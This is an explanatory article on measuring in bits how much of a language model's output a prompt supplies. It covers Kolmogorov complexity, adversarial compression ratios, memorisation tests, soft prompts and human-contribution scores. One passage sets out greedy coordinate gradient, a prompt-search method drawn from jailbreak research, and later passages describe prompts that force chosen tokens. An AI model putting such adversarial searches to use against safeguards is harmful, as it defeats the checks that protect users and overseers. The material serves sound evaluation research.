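# Measuring in bits how much of an answer a prompt supplies

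## What does it mean to say how much of an answer a prompt supplies?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, the prompt, and continues it. The same model can fail at a problem under one prompt and solve it under another, so people who test these models work hard to find instructions, hints and worked examples that help. When such a prompt succeeds, it is often unclear whether it drew on something the model could already do or whether its writer put the answer in. Since the 1960s mathematicians have had a way to measure how much information one text holds about another. A number of researchers now apply it, or simpler related measures, to prompts and give the results in bits.

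Suppose two people give the same model the same theorem. One adds the words "prove this carefully", and the other adds a complete proof and asks the model to write one out. Both get back a correct proof, and a grader who sees only the output gives both full marks, although the first result shows something about the model's mathematical ability and the second shows that it can copy. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the same problem in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on examples of a task. The model's score before fine-tuning can be the same whether an ability is latent or missing, and in either case the score can rise with more examples.

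Looking at the two prompts would settle the case of the proofs, because one is three words long and the other is a page long. Most cases are less clear. Pass (2026) observes in *The Value of a Prompt* that a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt can be irrelevant or even harmful, so the number of words does not measure a prompt's value. The number of words does limit what the prompt can have contained, but stating that limit requires some definitions.

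### Tokens, surprisal and code length

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four equally likely options takes two bits, and a choice among N takes log₂ N. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ objects, a little over a million.

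Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives a usual vocabulary size of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries and a rough figure of four bytes of text per token. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several vocabularies, including 32,768 entries for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for gpt-oss. If every token were equally likely, identifying one would take exactly 15 bits with the smaller vocabulary and about 17.6 bits with the larger.

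At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "the square root of sixteen is", nearly all the probability falls on one or two tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, and the text's surprisal is minus the base-two logarithm of that probability. A token with probability one half adds one bit to the surprisal, a token with probability 1/1,024 adds ten, and a token with probability one adds nothing.

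Surprisal is also a length, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) explains. Suppose a sender encodes each message as a string of zeros and ones. No string may be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where one message ends. This limits how many short strings the sender can use. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2 to the power of minus the length, over all the strings, cannot exceed one. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 reach that limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. To keep messages short on average, the sender gives shorter strings to likelier messages. The Shannon-Fano code does this by giving a message of probability p a string less than one bit longer than its surprisal, log₂(1/p).

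Arithmetic coding suits long texts because it turns the entire sequence of tokens into a single number between 0 and 1, so rounding adds to the length only once. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that an arithmetic code that uses a model's probabilities is almost as short as the text's surprisal under that model. Rinberg and colleagues quote a compression ratio of about 0.33 for the common program gzip on most text, and about 0.1 for arithmetic coding with a language model on text such as Wikipedia. If a token is four bytes (32 bits), a ratio of 0.1 means roughly 3.2 bits per token.

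That figure leaves out the bits needed to describe the model, which the receiver must already have. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) defines the full description length of a text as the complexity of the model, including all its parameters, plus the length of the text once the model has encoded it. Someone who studies prompts can usually take the model as given, since it is the same with and without the prompt. But every surprisal then depends on the model used, and a proof that takes 200 bits to encode with one model may take 2,000 with another.

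### Kolmogorov complexity

Surprisal requires a probability distribution, but Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently, applies to a single object without one. The Kolmogorov complexity K(z) of a string z is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints z and then stops, on a fixed universal machine (one that can imitate any other). The first n binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them once n is specified, which takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. A record of n coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to n, because hardly any such record can be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself.

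The choice of machine or programming language shifts K by at most a constant. A compiler can translate a Java program into LISP, and the compiler's length does not depend on z. This constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*), so K means very little for a one-word answer.

A bit count for an answer has to come with a statement of the alternatives, because the count depends on them. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source that can emit only two messages has an average surprisal of at most one bit, however long and intricate the messages are. Similarly, answering "C" on a multiple-choice test takes two bits as a choice among four, but writing the sentence printed beside the C from nothing might take a hundred.

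To compare a prompt with an answer one needs the conditional form. K(z | p), read "K of z given p", is the length of the shortest program that prints z when it receives p as a free extra input. The difference

K(z) − K(z | p)

is the algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits that p saves in describing z. *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) retraces Kolmogorov's argument for the name. An extra input cannot lengthen the shortest program, because a program is free to ignore it, so whatever shortening occurs is information that the input holds about the target. (Grünwald and Vitányi condition on the shortest program for p instead of p itself, which makes the quantity symmetric and changes it only by logarithmic terms.) Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, apply the same test to a whole dataset: a capability, such as the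 answering of subquestions, helps with the data exactly when the shortest program that produces the labels gets shorter with access to it.

The definition at first seems to fit the two proof prompts. When the prompt contains the proof, a program that copies its input suffices, so K(z | p) is close to zero and the prompt supplies nearly all of the K(z) bits. With "prove this carefully", K(z | p) is still about K(z). But K doesn't account for running time. A few lines of code that try every possible proof in order until one proves the theorem count as a short program, even if the search would take longer than the universe will last. By that standard, the pasted proof may supply very little information. K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for arbitrary strings.

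Pass avoids the uncomputability of K by using the language model itself as the reference machine. A program is then a string of random bits that determines which tokens the model picks, and the shortest string that makes it output z is longer than the surprisal of z by less than two bits. The drop in surprisal when the prompt p is added can therefore replace K(z) − K(z | p), and anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can compute it.

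### The rule and what it leaves over

Statisticians use these lengths to choose between explanations, by way of the two-part code. In the notation of *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest sum L(H) + L(D | H): the bits that describe the rule, plus the bits that describe the data with the rule's help. Take a table of 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Sent as they stand, they cost 1,000 bits. If a rule that takes 60 bits to state gets all but ten of them right, the sender can transmit the rule and then the positions of the ten exceptions, at 10 bits each, for a total of about 160. (Prequential coding, an alternative, skips the statement of the rule and lets the receiver's model learn from each label as it arrives.)

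A prompt can take the place of the rule. The first part is then the description length of the prompt, and the second is the target's surprisal given the prompt. With "Prove this carefully" as the prompt, the first part is very short and nearly all the bits are in the second. Pasting in the proof moves nearly all of them to the first. If the two parts add up to less than the target's surprisal without the prompt, the prompt has reduced the surprisal by more bits than it takes to describe the prompt, and the difference must have come from the model.

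The sum alone does not reveal whether a prompt contains the answer. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) corrects the usual account of two-part codes in the same way. If the hypothesis is the shortest program that prints the data, it allows these data and no others, so the second part is empty and no other split gives a smaller total. According to the paper, the aim is instead a description of nearly the same total length whose first part is simple. For prompts, then, the split between the parts matters as much as their sum.

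The length of the first part also depends on a convention. Shaw and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver who agree on a code for hypotheses before any data arrive, and they stress that the minimum total length varies with this potentially arbitrary choice. A prompt in plain English takes fewer bits under a code built for English than under one that treats all tokens alike.

### Length as a ceiling

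At most 2ᵐ different messages fit into m bits. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that, among all strings of length n, the fraction with complexity m or less is at most 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ. This means that at most one string in 1,024 can be compressed by ten bits or more.

The same kind of limit applies to what a prompt holds about a target. One way to produce z is to write out p first and then go on from p to z. This detour costs K(p) + K(z | p) bits, and the shortest program for z cannot be longer than the detour by more than a constant. Rearranged, the inequality reads

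K(z) − K(z | p) ≤ K(p) + constant.

The information a prompt holds about the target is at most the prompt's total information, which is at most about its own length. So a short prompt cannot contain a long incompressible answer. But a long prompt need not contain any of the answer. For example, ten thousand tokens of recipes are many times longer than the proof and contain none of it.

An experiment by Rinberg and colleagues shows how far the use of a channel can fall short of its capacity. Haiku, the small model in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The larger model Opus answers them, passing exactly ten bits to Haiku, which then revises its solution. Ten bits are enough to specify any answer in AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yet Haiku went on to solve an average of only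 6.9 per cent of the 34 AIME problems that it had missed and Opus could solve. When Haiku answered its own questions, with no outside information, it solved 10.8 per cent. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that the ten bits helped.

With a real model, the drop in surprisal can exceed the length of the prompt. Pass gives the example of a one-token trigger that raises the probability of a long output by hundreds of bits, and compares it to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message. The ceiling still applies to what the token contains, which is about 17 bits. The rest of the output was already in the model. Short prompts can do this for some targets but not all, because a model that always picks its most probable next token gives one output per prompt, and so has no more outputs than there are prompts. The drop can also be negative, since a model, unlike a shortest program, may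 fail to ignore a misleading input.

### Twenty tokens, two answers

A vocabulary of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 tokens is between those of Mistral Large 2 and gpt-oss in size. It allows (2¹⁷)²⁰ = 2³⁴⁰ different twenty-token prompts, so a twenty-token prompt carries at most 340 bits. Rinberg and colleagues also use about 17 bits per token as an upper bound. An ordinary English sentence of twenty tokens, at 3.2 bits each, carries about 64 bits. The 340-bit limit covers the worst case, in which someone chooses every token to pack in as much information as possible, whether or not the prompt makes sense.

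The answer to a four-option question needs 2 bits. The prompt is long enough to hold that answer 170 times, so its length gives no reason to think the model, rather than the prompt, supplied the answer.

Now suppose the target is a 500-token proof, and that specifying each token to a model given only the theorem takes 1.5 bits. The whole proof then takes 750 bits, but the twenty-token prompt can hold at most 340. If the model still writes out this proof reliably after that prompt, at least 410 of the 750 bits came from the model. A prompt would need 45 tokens to hold all 750 bits.

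The conclusion depends on the assumed rate of 1.5 bits per token. At the Wikipedia rate of 3.2, the proof would take 1,600 bits, which would strengthen the conclusion. Below 0.68, which a proof full of stock phrases might reach, the whole text would fit into the prompt.

A more serious difficulty is that 750 bits are needed to specify one exact wording, while a grader accepts any valid proof. Suppose the text has 410 places where either of two equally probable wordings would do. There are then 2⁴¹⁰ acceptable versions, and the number of bits needed to produce any one of them falls from 750 to 340, which is exactly what the prompt can hold. The twenty tokens might even name the proof's key idea and leave the model to fill in routine steps. Pass shows that the measure can also overstate what a prompt contributes. If the target is a proof the model can find unaided plus a random string, and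 the prompt supplies the string, the prompt is credited with every bit of the string even though it didn't help with the mathematics. His remedy, where possible, is to make the target a standard form of the result, or the output of a program that checks proofs, so that wording and padding don't affect the count.

### Carried bits, prompt value and the model's share

The example involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The carried bits are the description length of the prompt under a stated code. The prompt value is the number of bits the prompt saves in producing the target with a given model. The model's contribution is the part of the target that neither the prompt nor luck in the sampling supplied.

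Rinberg and colleagues' control condition shows how much of an improvement can come from the model itself. In their main result, ten bits recover 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the small model, Haiku, and the large model, Opus, on the easier benchmarks. But Haiku alone, answering its own questions, did at least three quarters as well as Haiku with Opus on all eight benchmarks. Opus helped most clearly on geometry problems, where the recovery rate rose from 28.1 to 37.3 per cent. Most of the improvement came from Haiku's further work on the problem, so crediting all of it to the ten bits would overstate their contribution several times over.

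Without a model, the 500-token proof takes 8,500 bits to encode, at 17 bits per token. (This starting figure is again a convention; gzip, at its usual ratio, would need about 5,300 bits for a text of this size.) The unprompted model reduces the figure to 750 bits, so its general knowledge of language and mathematics saves 7,750. Suppose that after the twenty-token prompt the model produces the exact proof one time in four, which leaves a surprisal of 2 bits. The prompt value is then 748 bits. The prompt carried at most 340 bits, so the model supplied at least 408 of the 748. If the prompt instead contains the proof and the model copies it correctly one time in four, the prompt value is still 748 bits, but the prompt could have carried all of them, and the model need only have contributed the ability to copy.

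## How short can a prompt be and still produce a given text?

One can treat a prompt as a program and the language model as the machine that runs it. The shortest prompt that makes the model output a given text then corresponds to the shortest program in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If that prompt contains far fewer bits than the text, the rest must have come from the model. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test whether a model has memorised particular texts from its training data, partly because courts may have to decide whether developers have misused copyrighted work.

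Older tests of memorisation had trouble separating the prompt's contribution from the model's. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) surveys the definitions. Under one, a training text is extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that such a prompt may include the entire text with an instruction to repeat it. Under another, the model is given the text's opening, usually 50 tokens, and has to continue it word for word. A developer can hide memorisation from this test by instructing the model not to recite the text, even though it is still stored in the model's parameters.

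### The adversarial compression ratio

A limit on the prompt's length deals with both problems, because the tester may use any prompt at all so long as it is short. For a model M and a target y, the adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes M output exactly y, and the vertical bars count tokens. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each prompt has one output. If the shortest prompt for a 30-token quotation has 20 tokens, the ratio is 1.5.

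A training text counts as memorised when its ratio exceeds a threshold, τ(y), which may differ from text to text. Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold to 1 in their experiments but suggest stricter choices. It could be the ratio that an ordinary compressor, such as gzip or SMAZ (a program for short strings), achieves on the same text. It could also be the ratio that arithmetic coding achieves with a different language model that was certainly not trained on the text. These thresholds account for text that is easy to compress even if the model hasn't memorised it. Many fewer texts counted as memorised when the threshold was SMAZ's ratio.

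Some outputs have a very high ratio even though the model may never have stored them. The instruction "count from 1 to 1000" is a few tokens long and produces thousands. Schwarzschild's team treat such prompts as a grey area outside the scope of their work, which concerns creative writing. The ratio therefore cannot distinguish text the model has memorized from text it works out. In both cases the model supplied the text, since the instruction does not contain the numbers between 1 and 1000.

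### Searching for the shortest prompt

A vocabulary of 50,304 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens, which is too many to try. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore use greedy coordinate gradient, a search method from work on making chat models break their rules. It starts from random tokens. For every position, it uses the gradient of the target's surprisal to list the replacement tokens most likely to lower that surprisal. It then builds a batch of new prompts, each with one token replaced from that position's list, keeps the best one and repeats.

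An outer procedure, MiniPrompt, varies the prompt's length. It begins with five tokens and allows the search 200 steps. If the model outputs the exact target, MiniPrompt restarts the search from a random prompt one token shorter. If the search fails, it adds five tokens and allows 20 per cent more steps. It stops when the next length it would try is at or below one that has failed, or at or above one that has worked. For example, after successes at ten and nine tokens and a failure at eight, it reports nine.

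The search gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, because when it fails at eight tokens, another random start or a better method might still find an eight-token prompt. The reported ratio is therefore a lower bound. If it is 1.5, the true ratio is at least 1.5, but a text with a reported ratio of 0.8 could still compress. When Schwarzschild's team replaced the gradients with random substitutions, the search did slightly worse, but the differences between types of text were the same.

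### Which texts compress

The main experiments used Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters and a public training set. For 100 famous quotations, the average ratio was 1.17, and 47 per cent had a ratio above 1. After ChatGPT paraphrased the same quotations, the average fell to 0.68, and only 11 per cent had a ratio above 1. For sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training set, the average ratio was between those for the famous quotations and recent news. The Wikipedia sentences that compressed appear many times on the internet, such as a stock description of a historic apartment building in Indianapolis.

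Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried two kinds of text the model could not have memorised: sentences from Associated Press articles of November 2023, which are newer than the model, and 100 random sequences of 3 to 17 tokens. They never found a prompt shorter than the target for either.

This result is expected for the random sequences from the same counting argument that limits how many strings can be compressed. With 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary, at most one random sequence in about 50,000 can have a ratio above 1, whatever the model or search method. The news sentences are better evidence because counting does not rule out short prompts for ordinary English.

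The ratio falls after paraphrasing, which shows that it measures memory of exact wording, a narrow kind of memorisation. Satvaty and colleagues review work in which counting near-copies as well as exact copies could double the measured amount of memorisation. They also describe how a model can reveal a person's telephone number in a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data, which a test for the original sentence would miss.

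### Why counting tokens misleads

The ratio treats a prompt token and an output token as equal, but they can hold very different amounts of information. If a language model that has never seen the 30-token quotation needs 3 bits per token to encode it, the quotation holds 90 bits. The search for the prompt could choose any of 50,304 tokens at each of twenty positions, so each token can carry log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits and the whole prompt can carry 312. The token ratio is 1.5, but in bits nothing was compressed, because the prompt can carry more than three times as much information as the quotation holds.

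At four bytes per token, the quotation takes 960 bits as plain text. Gzip, an ordinary compressor, would reduce that to about 320 bits at its usual ratio, though it does worse on texts this short. The twenty-token prompt takes about as many bits as the gzip version, and arithmetic coding with a language model takes far fewer than either.

The token ratio would have to exceed 15.6/3, or 5.2, for the prompt to carry fewer bits than the quotation. The average for famous quotations is far lower, at 1.17, but some cases come closer. With the chat model Llama-2-7B-chat, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the instruction to give a famous quote, followed by the two tokens "Iron imper", produced a quotation beginning "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". Two tokens from Llama's vocabulary of roughly 30,000 carry at most 30 bits, too few for the full quotation at 3 bits per token. But "imper"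 is the opening of its first word, and the instruction, which the ratio leaves out, had already narrowed the choice to famous quotations. If the model can recite a thousand of them, ten bits are enough to pick one, and the model supplies nearly all the wording.

Schwarzschild and colleagues knew they could have used a language model to measure the information in the input and output. They chose to count tokens because token counts are easier to explain to people outside the field, including lawyers. They also argue that a developer can change a text's surprisal by rescaling the model's probabilities without changing what the model outputs.

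The news sentences are the best evidence for using a ratio of 1 as the threshold. A 30-token news sentence at 3 bits per token would fit into six prompt tokens, but the search never found a prompt of even 29. Either the model uses very little of its prompt's capacity, or the search misses short prompts that would work. In these experiments, a ratio above 1 did distinguish training text from new text, although the bit counts don't predict this. The result depends on the search method. If a better method found 20-token prompts for new sentences of this length, a ratio of 1.5 would no longer be evidence of memorisation.

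The problem affects comparisons of the same text before and after a change to the model less, because the bits per prompt token stay the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget 5 per cent of them. After 16 steps of forgetting, the model could not complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but prompts shorter than the answers still produced a considerable share of them. In a similar comparison, nearly as much text remained compressible after other researchers had trained Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter.

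### If many prompts work

Naming one particular twenty-token prompt takes 312 bits, but fewer are enough if many prompts produce the quotation, because any of them will do. Suppose the sender and the receiver share a long random list of twenty-token prompts. The sender can transmit the position of the first prompt on the list that works, which takes about log₂(1/f) bits if a fraction f of all prompts works.

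The saving could be large. Suppose that at each of the twenty positions, any of 4,096 tokens would work, regardless of the choices elsewhere. Then 12 of the 15.6 bits at each position make no difference, and naming a working prompt takes about 72 bits. That is less than the quotation's 90, so the prompt did compress it after all. The adversarial compression ratio depends only on the length of one prompt, so it would be the same if only one prompt worked.

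For ordinary programs, the length of the shortest program that prints a string is closely linked to the number of programs that print it. Pass cites Levin's coding theorem, which concerns a universal machine that receives random bits as its program. Under this theorem, the length of the shortest program for a string equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the machine outputs that string, up to a constant. So if a great many long programs print a string, a short one does too. Pass's counterpart for language models concerns random bits rather than prompts, and no such theorem links the number of working prompts to the length of the shortest one. A model might respond correctly to 2²⁴⁰ prompts of twenty tokens but to no prompt of five tokens, even though five tokens can carry more than the 72 bits needed.

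Another way to measure a prompt's length is to use the model's own probabilities. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) defines a complexity that measures a program by its Shannon-Fano code length under a language model, given the context, instead of its length in tokens. If the model already continues "1,3,5,7,9" with the right numbers, the program is empty and its length is zero bits. By this measure, an ordinary English prompt of twenty tokens would take only about 64 bits. A prompt such as "Iron imper" would take many bits for its length in tokens, and a longer string of unrelated tokens could take more than the 15.6 bits per token of a uniform code.

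### Prompts that a person might write

*Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) also measures length, but counts only plausible, human-readable prompts. It defines the prompting complexity of a text t for a model f, written Ψ_f(t), as the length of the shortest such prompt that makes f output t when f chooses tokens deterministically. In Cosma's example, Alice asks a model to expand a few rough notes into a polished email, and Bob replies in the same way. For anyone with access to the same model, the useful information is in the notes, and the email's prompting complexity is the length of the shortest notes that would produce it.

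The choice of machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Cosma notes that no such guarantee holds for prompts. A text that one model produces from a short prompt may be impossible to get from another model with any prompt. Prompting complexity therefore depends on both the text and the model, including the model's vocabulary and the template around the user's words.

The length of the shortest prompt is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. A model accepts prompts only up to a fixed length, so one could in principle run them all. Pass points out that this takes exponential time and that no faster method is known. Limiting the search to plausible text still leaves about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion, typical English prompts of twenty tokens. In practice, the search again gives only an upper bound.

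Cosma adds two definitions for the many cases where exact wording doesn't matter. Soft prompting complexity allows any output within a chosen distance of the target, such as one with a changed comma. Behavioural prompting complexity, Ψ_f(B), is the length of the shortest plausible prompt whose output satisfies a specification B, such as being a valid proof of a given theorem. It is never greater than the prompting complexity of any single text that satisfies B. If "prove this carefully" leads the model to some valid proof, the behavioural complexity is at most the length of those three words, while a particular wording of the proof may need a much longer prompt. Cosma presents these definitions as a research agenda for measuring which texts and behaviours short prompts can produce.

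The behavioural version suits questions about ability, because ability tests normally accept any correct answer. A low value is strong evidence about the model only when the specification is hard to satisfy. For a specification such as "outputs the letter C", even the shortest prompt may contain the answer.

### Forcing a single token

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied the shortest possible target, a single token. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt placed before that text makes the model produce it. For 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens each, they searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the true next token the model's first choice. They succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time with each of three models.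 They also reached the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85 per cent of the time.

These numbers are weak evidence of what the models have learned. One of the three, Falcon-7b, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so specifying one token takes 16 bits, while a ten-token prompt can carry 160. The search also works for wrong answers. Bhargava and colleagues used four prompt tokens or fewer to make some of the model's least likely next tokens its most likely. If a search can force either "Paris" or "Lima" as the capital of France, its success with "Paris" is no evidence that the model has learned geography.

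When target tokens were drawn evenly from the most to the least likely, ten-token prompts made Falcon-7b produce only 46 per cent of them. Among the tokens it did produce, unlikely ones did not need longer prompts than likely ones. A prompt can have ten times the necessary capacity and still fail, because the model may not produce the target in response to any of the prompts that the search tries.

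Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single layer of self-attention, the part of a model through which tokens exchange information. The text already in place shifts the layer's output, and a prompt of k tokens can counteract that shift by at most k times a constant, so no prompt of that length can reach a target that requires a larger correction. The theorem doesn't extend to a complete model, and the experiments don't cover outputs longer than one token.

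### A whole text in one vector

A model converts each prompt token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. Researchers with access to the model's internals can skip the tokens and adjust the vectors directly. The result is called a soft prompt, and it may take the place of only one token in the input while holding far more information than a token does.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much one vector can hold. They left the model unchanged, placed a single vector before a text, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text as well as possible. They did this separately for each text. A text counted as recovered if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of its tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct tokens up to that point. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

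| Type of text | Longest text recovered, in tokens | Average bits saved by the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

By the token count, the ratio for a book passage is 1,568, which would be overwhelming evidence of memorisation. But the model did equally well on fan fiction that it could not have seen in training. The vector held the text. The numbers also support counting in bits. The model recovered half as many tokens of random words as of prose, because it can predict much of the prose without help, but the bits saved were nearly the same. (This held for the Llama models. The older Pythia models saved more bits on random words than on prose.)

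Kuratov and colleagues calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can in theory hold 32,768 bits, enough for 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Llama-3.2-1B, which uses vectors of that size, recovered 512 tokens of book text from one vector. The vector reduced the number of bits needed to encode the text by 2,120, about 6 per cent of its theoretical capacity. With 16 vectors, the model recovered 7,168 tokens.

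These capacities matter when soft prompts are used to test models. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes using soft prompts to measure the distance between a model and a behaviour, and demonstrates the method on language, chess and pathfinding. If a soft prompt needs little optimisation to produce a behaviour, that would suggest the model was already close to it. But a vector that can hold 4,800 bits could in principle store the answers to 2,400 four-option questions, so success on a small fixed set of questions may come entirely from the vector.

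### What the model stores

Another approach is to count the bits stored in the model, which requires no search for a prompt and so avoids the problem of how much information a prompt token carries. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) train models on random sequences. These contain no pattern to learn, so any bits by which a trained model shortens them must be stored in its parameters. For GPT-type models, the total levels off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For real text, they count as memorised only the bits that the trained model saves beyond a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language.

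At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model the size of Pythia-1.4B could store about 5 billion bits, or 56 million quotations of 90 bits each, so it has room for any particular famous quotation. But a trillion tokens of training text, at 3 bits each, would come to about 600 times that capacity. A model trained on that much text can store only a small part of it word for word, so knowing that a text was in the training data is not enough to tell whether the model or the prompt supplied it.

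## How much more likely does the prompt make the answer?

A search for the shortest prompt takes many runs of the model and gives only an upper bound. A tester who already has a prompt and its output can skip the search and ask how much more probable the prompt made that output. For a prompt p and a target z, the answer in bits is

log₂ [P(z | p) / P(z)].

P(z | p) is the probability that the model outputs z after the prompt p, and P(z) is the probability that it outputs z without the prompt. The prompt value is the drop in the surprisal of z when the prompt is added.

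Suppose an output takes 250 bits without the prompt and 50 with it. The prompt supplies 200 bits, or 80 per cent of the output, and makes the output 2²⁰⁰ times as likely. The remaining 50 bits come from choices that the prompt left open and the model made by random sampling.

Information theorists call this formula pointwise mutual information, and Pass traces it to Robert Fano's 1961 work. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses a closely related formula to measure how hard a single test item is. It compares the log-probabilities that two versions of a model, one trained with the inputs and one without them, give to the correct label.

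### Adding up the tokens

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Each term compares the token's probability given the prompt and the preceding tokens with its probability given the preceding tokens alone. The last term is for the end-of-output marker, because the model must also stop in the right place.

Suppose the prompt is a note that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and the model replies "See you Thursday" with these probabilities:

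| Token | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Bits added to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| you | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Thursday | 1/64 | 1/2 | 5 |
| end of output | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1 |

The reply takes 11 bits without the prompt and 7 with it, so the prompt supplies 4 bits. Nearly all of the difference comes from one word of the reply.

For an output of n tokens, the calculation needs 2(n + 1) probabilities and no sampling. Pass shows that errors of up to 0.01 bits in each log-probability can add up to an error of about 10 bits in the value for a 500-token output.

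### A score for human contribution

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, divide the prompt value by the output's surprisal without the prompt, which gives the 80 per cent in the example above. They call this ratio the human contribution to the text, meaning its information content, not its creativity.

To test the score, they took 2,000 entries each from collections of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They asked models to polish the full text, or to write a new one from its summary, its title or a subject of two to four words. They left out the subject for poems, whose titles are about that short. In every domain, the score fell as the prompt supplied less of the original. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, repeated the test on 30 news articles with Llama-3.1-8B. The average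 score was 0.85 for polishing, 0.71 for a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject, but the scores fell in this order for only 23 of the 30 articles.

Dividing by the surprisal makes the score depend on the output's length. If the model in the first example adds paragraphs that take another 250 bits with or without the prompt, the prompt still supplies 200 bits, but its share drops from 80 to 40 per cent. Xie and colleagues found the same effect when they asked for longer texts from the same titles. They regard it as correct, because the person then supplied a smaller part of the text.

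Xie and colleagues also compared the score with human judgement. For each of 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs, three annotators chose the one with the greater human contribution. The majority agreed with the score's ordering in 95.93 per cent of pairs. However, the annotators saw only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded the closest cases, and most disagreements were among pairs less than 0.2 apart. The instructions also defined human contribution as the human input's information relative to the output's total. The agreement shows that people applying this definition by eye rank clear cases as the formula does, but it is not independent evidence for the definition.

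Xie and colleagues also tested whether adding an instruction to the prompts could artificially raise the score. They tried "Always choose words you rarely use" and, separately, "Mimic human writing", but neither had much effect. An instruction to use rare words can make the output more surprising, but it doesn't specify which words, so they remain hard to predict even with the prompt.

Many companies do not publish their models' token probabilities. For text from such models, Xie and colleagues used Llama-3 or a Mistral model as a substitute, and the score still fell in the expected order for text from six different generators. The substitute is good enough for ranking prompts, but a count in bits then describes the substitute rather than the model that wrote the text.

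### Scoring a text without its prompt

Often nobody has kept the prompt, so Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest contribution that could plausibly have led to a given text. They assume that the text would average no more than a fixed surprisal of b per token under any prompt that might really have produced it. If s is the text's average surprisal per token without a prompt, the estimate is 1 − b/s.

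They set b to the average plus one standard deviation over the outputs of 2,500 real user requests, which is about 0.79 bits per token for Llama-3. A text that averages 2 bits per token without a prompt would score 1 − 0.79/2, or about 60 per cent. On the same 1,500 pairs, this version agreed with the annotators 92.87 per cent of the time.

Once the model and the limit are fixed, the estimate depends only on how surprising the text is. Amin and colleagues calculate that random characters would typically score above 0.9. The estimate separated human from machine writing well on four collections of texts, as one would expect if people write less predictably than models do. But low surprisal may also mean that a person wrote something conventional.

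### What "without the prompt" means

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to using an empty context as the baseline for a prompt. They argue that even the least informative real request describes a task, so a model given nothing is a poor stand-in for zero human effort. An empty context doesn't specify even the language, the subject or the kind of document.

The results for subject prompts suggest that the subject itself supplies only part of the score. The articles that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for Amin and colleagues were a little over 200 words, or about 300 tokens. Their no-prompt estimates imply a surprisal of about 1.2 bits per token, or about 370 bits per article. A score of 0.49 is about 180 of those bits. A four-word subject is perhaps six tokens long and can carry at most about 100 bits. The other 80 bits or more must come from the fixed wording of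 the request, such as "generate a news article", or from what the model has learned about the subject.

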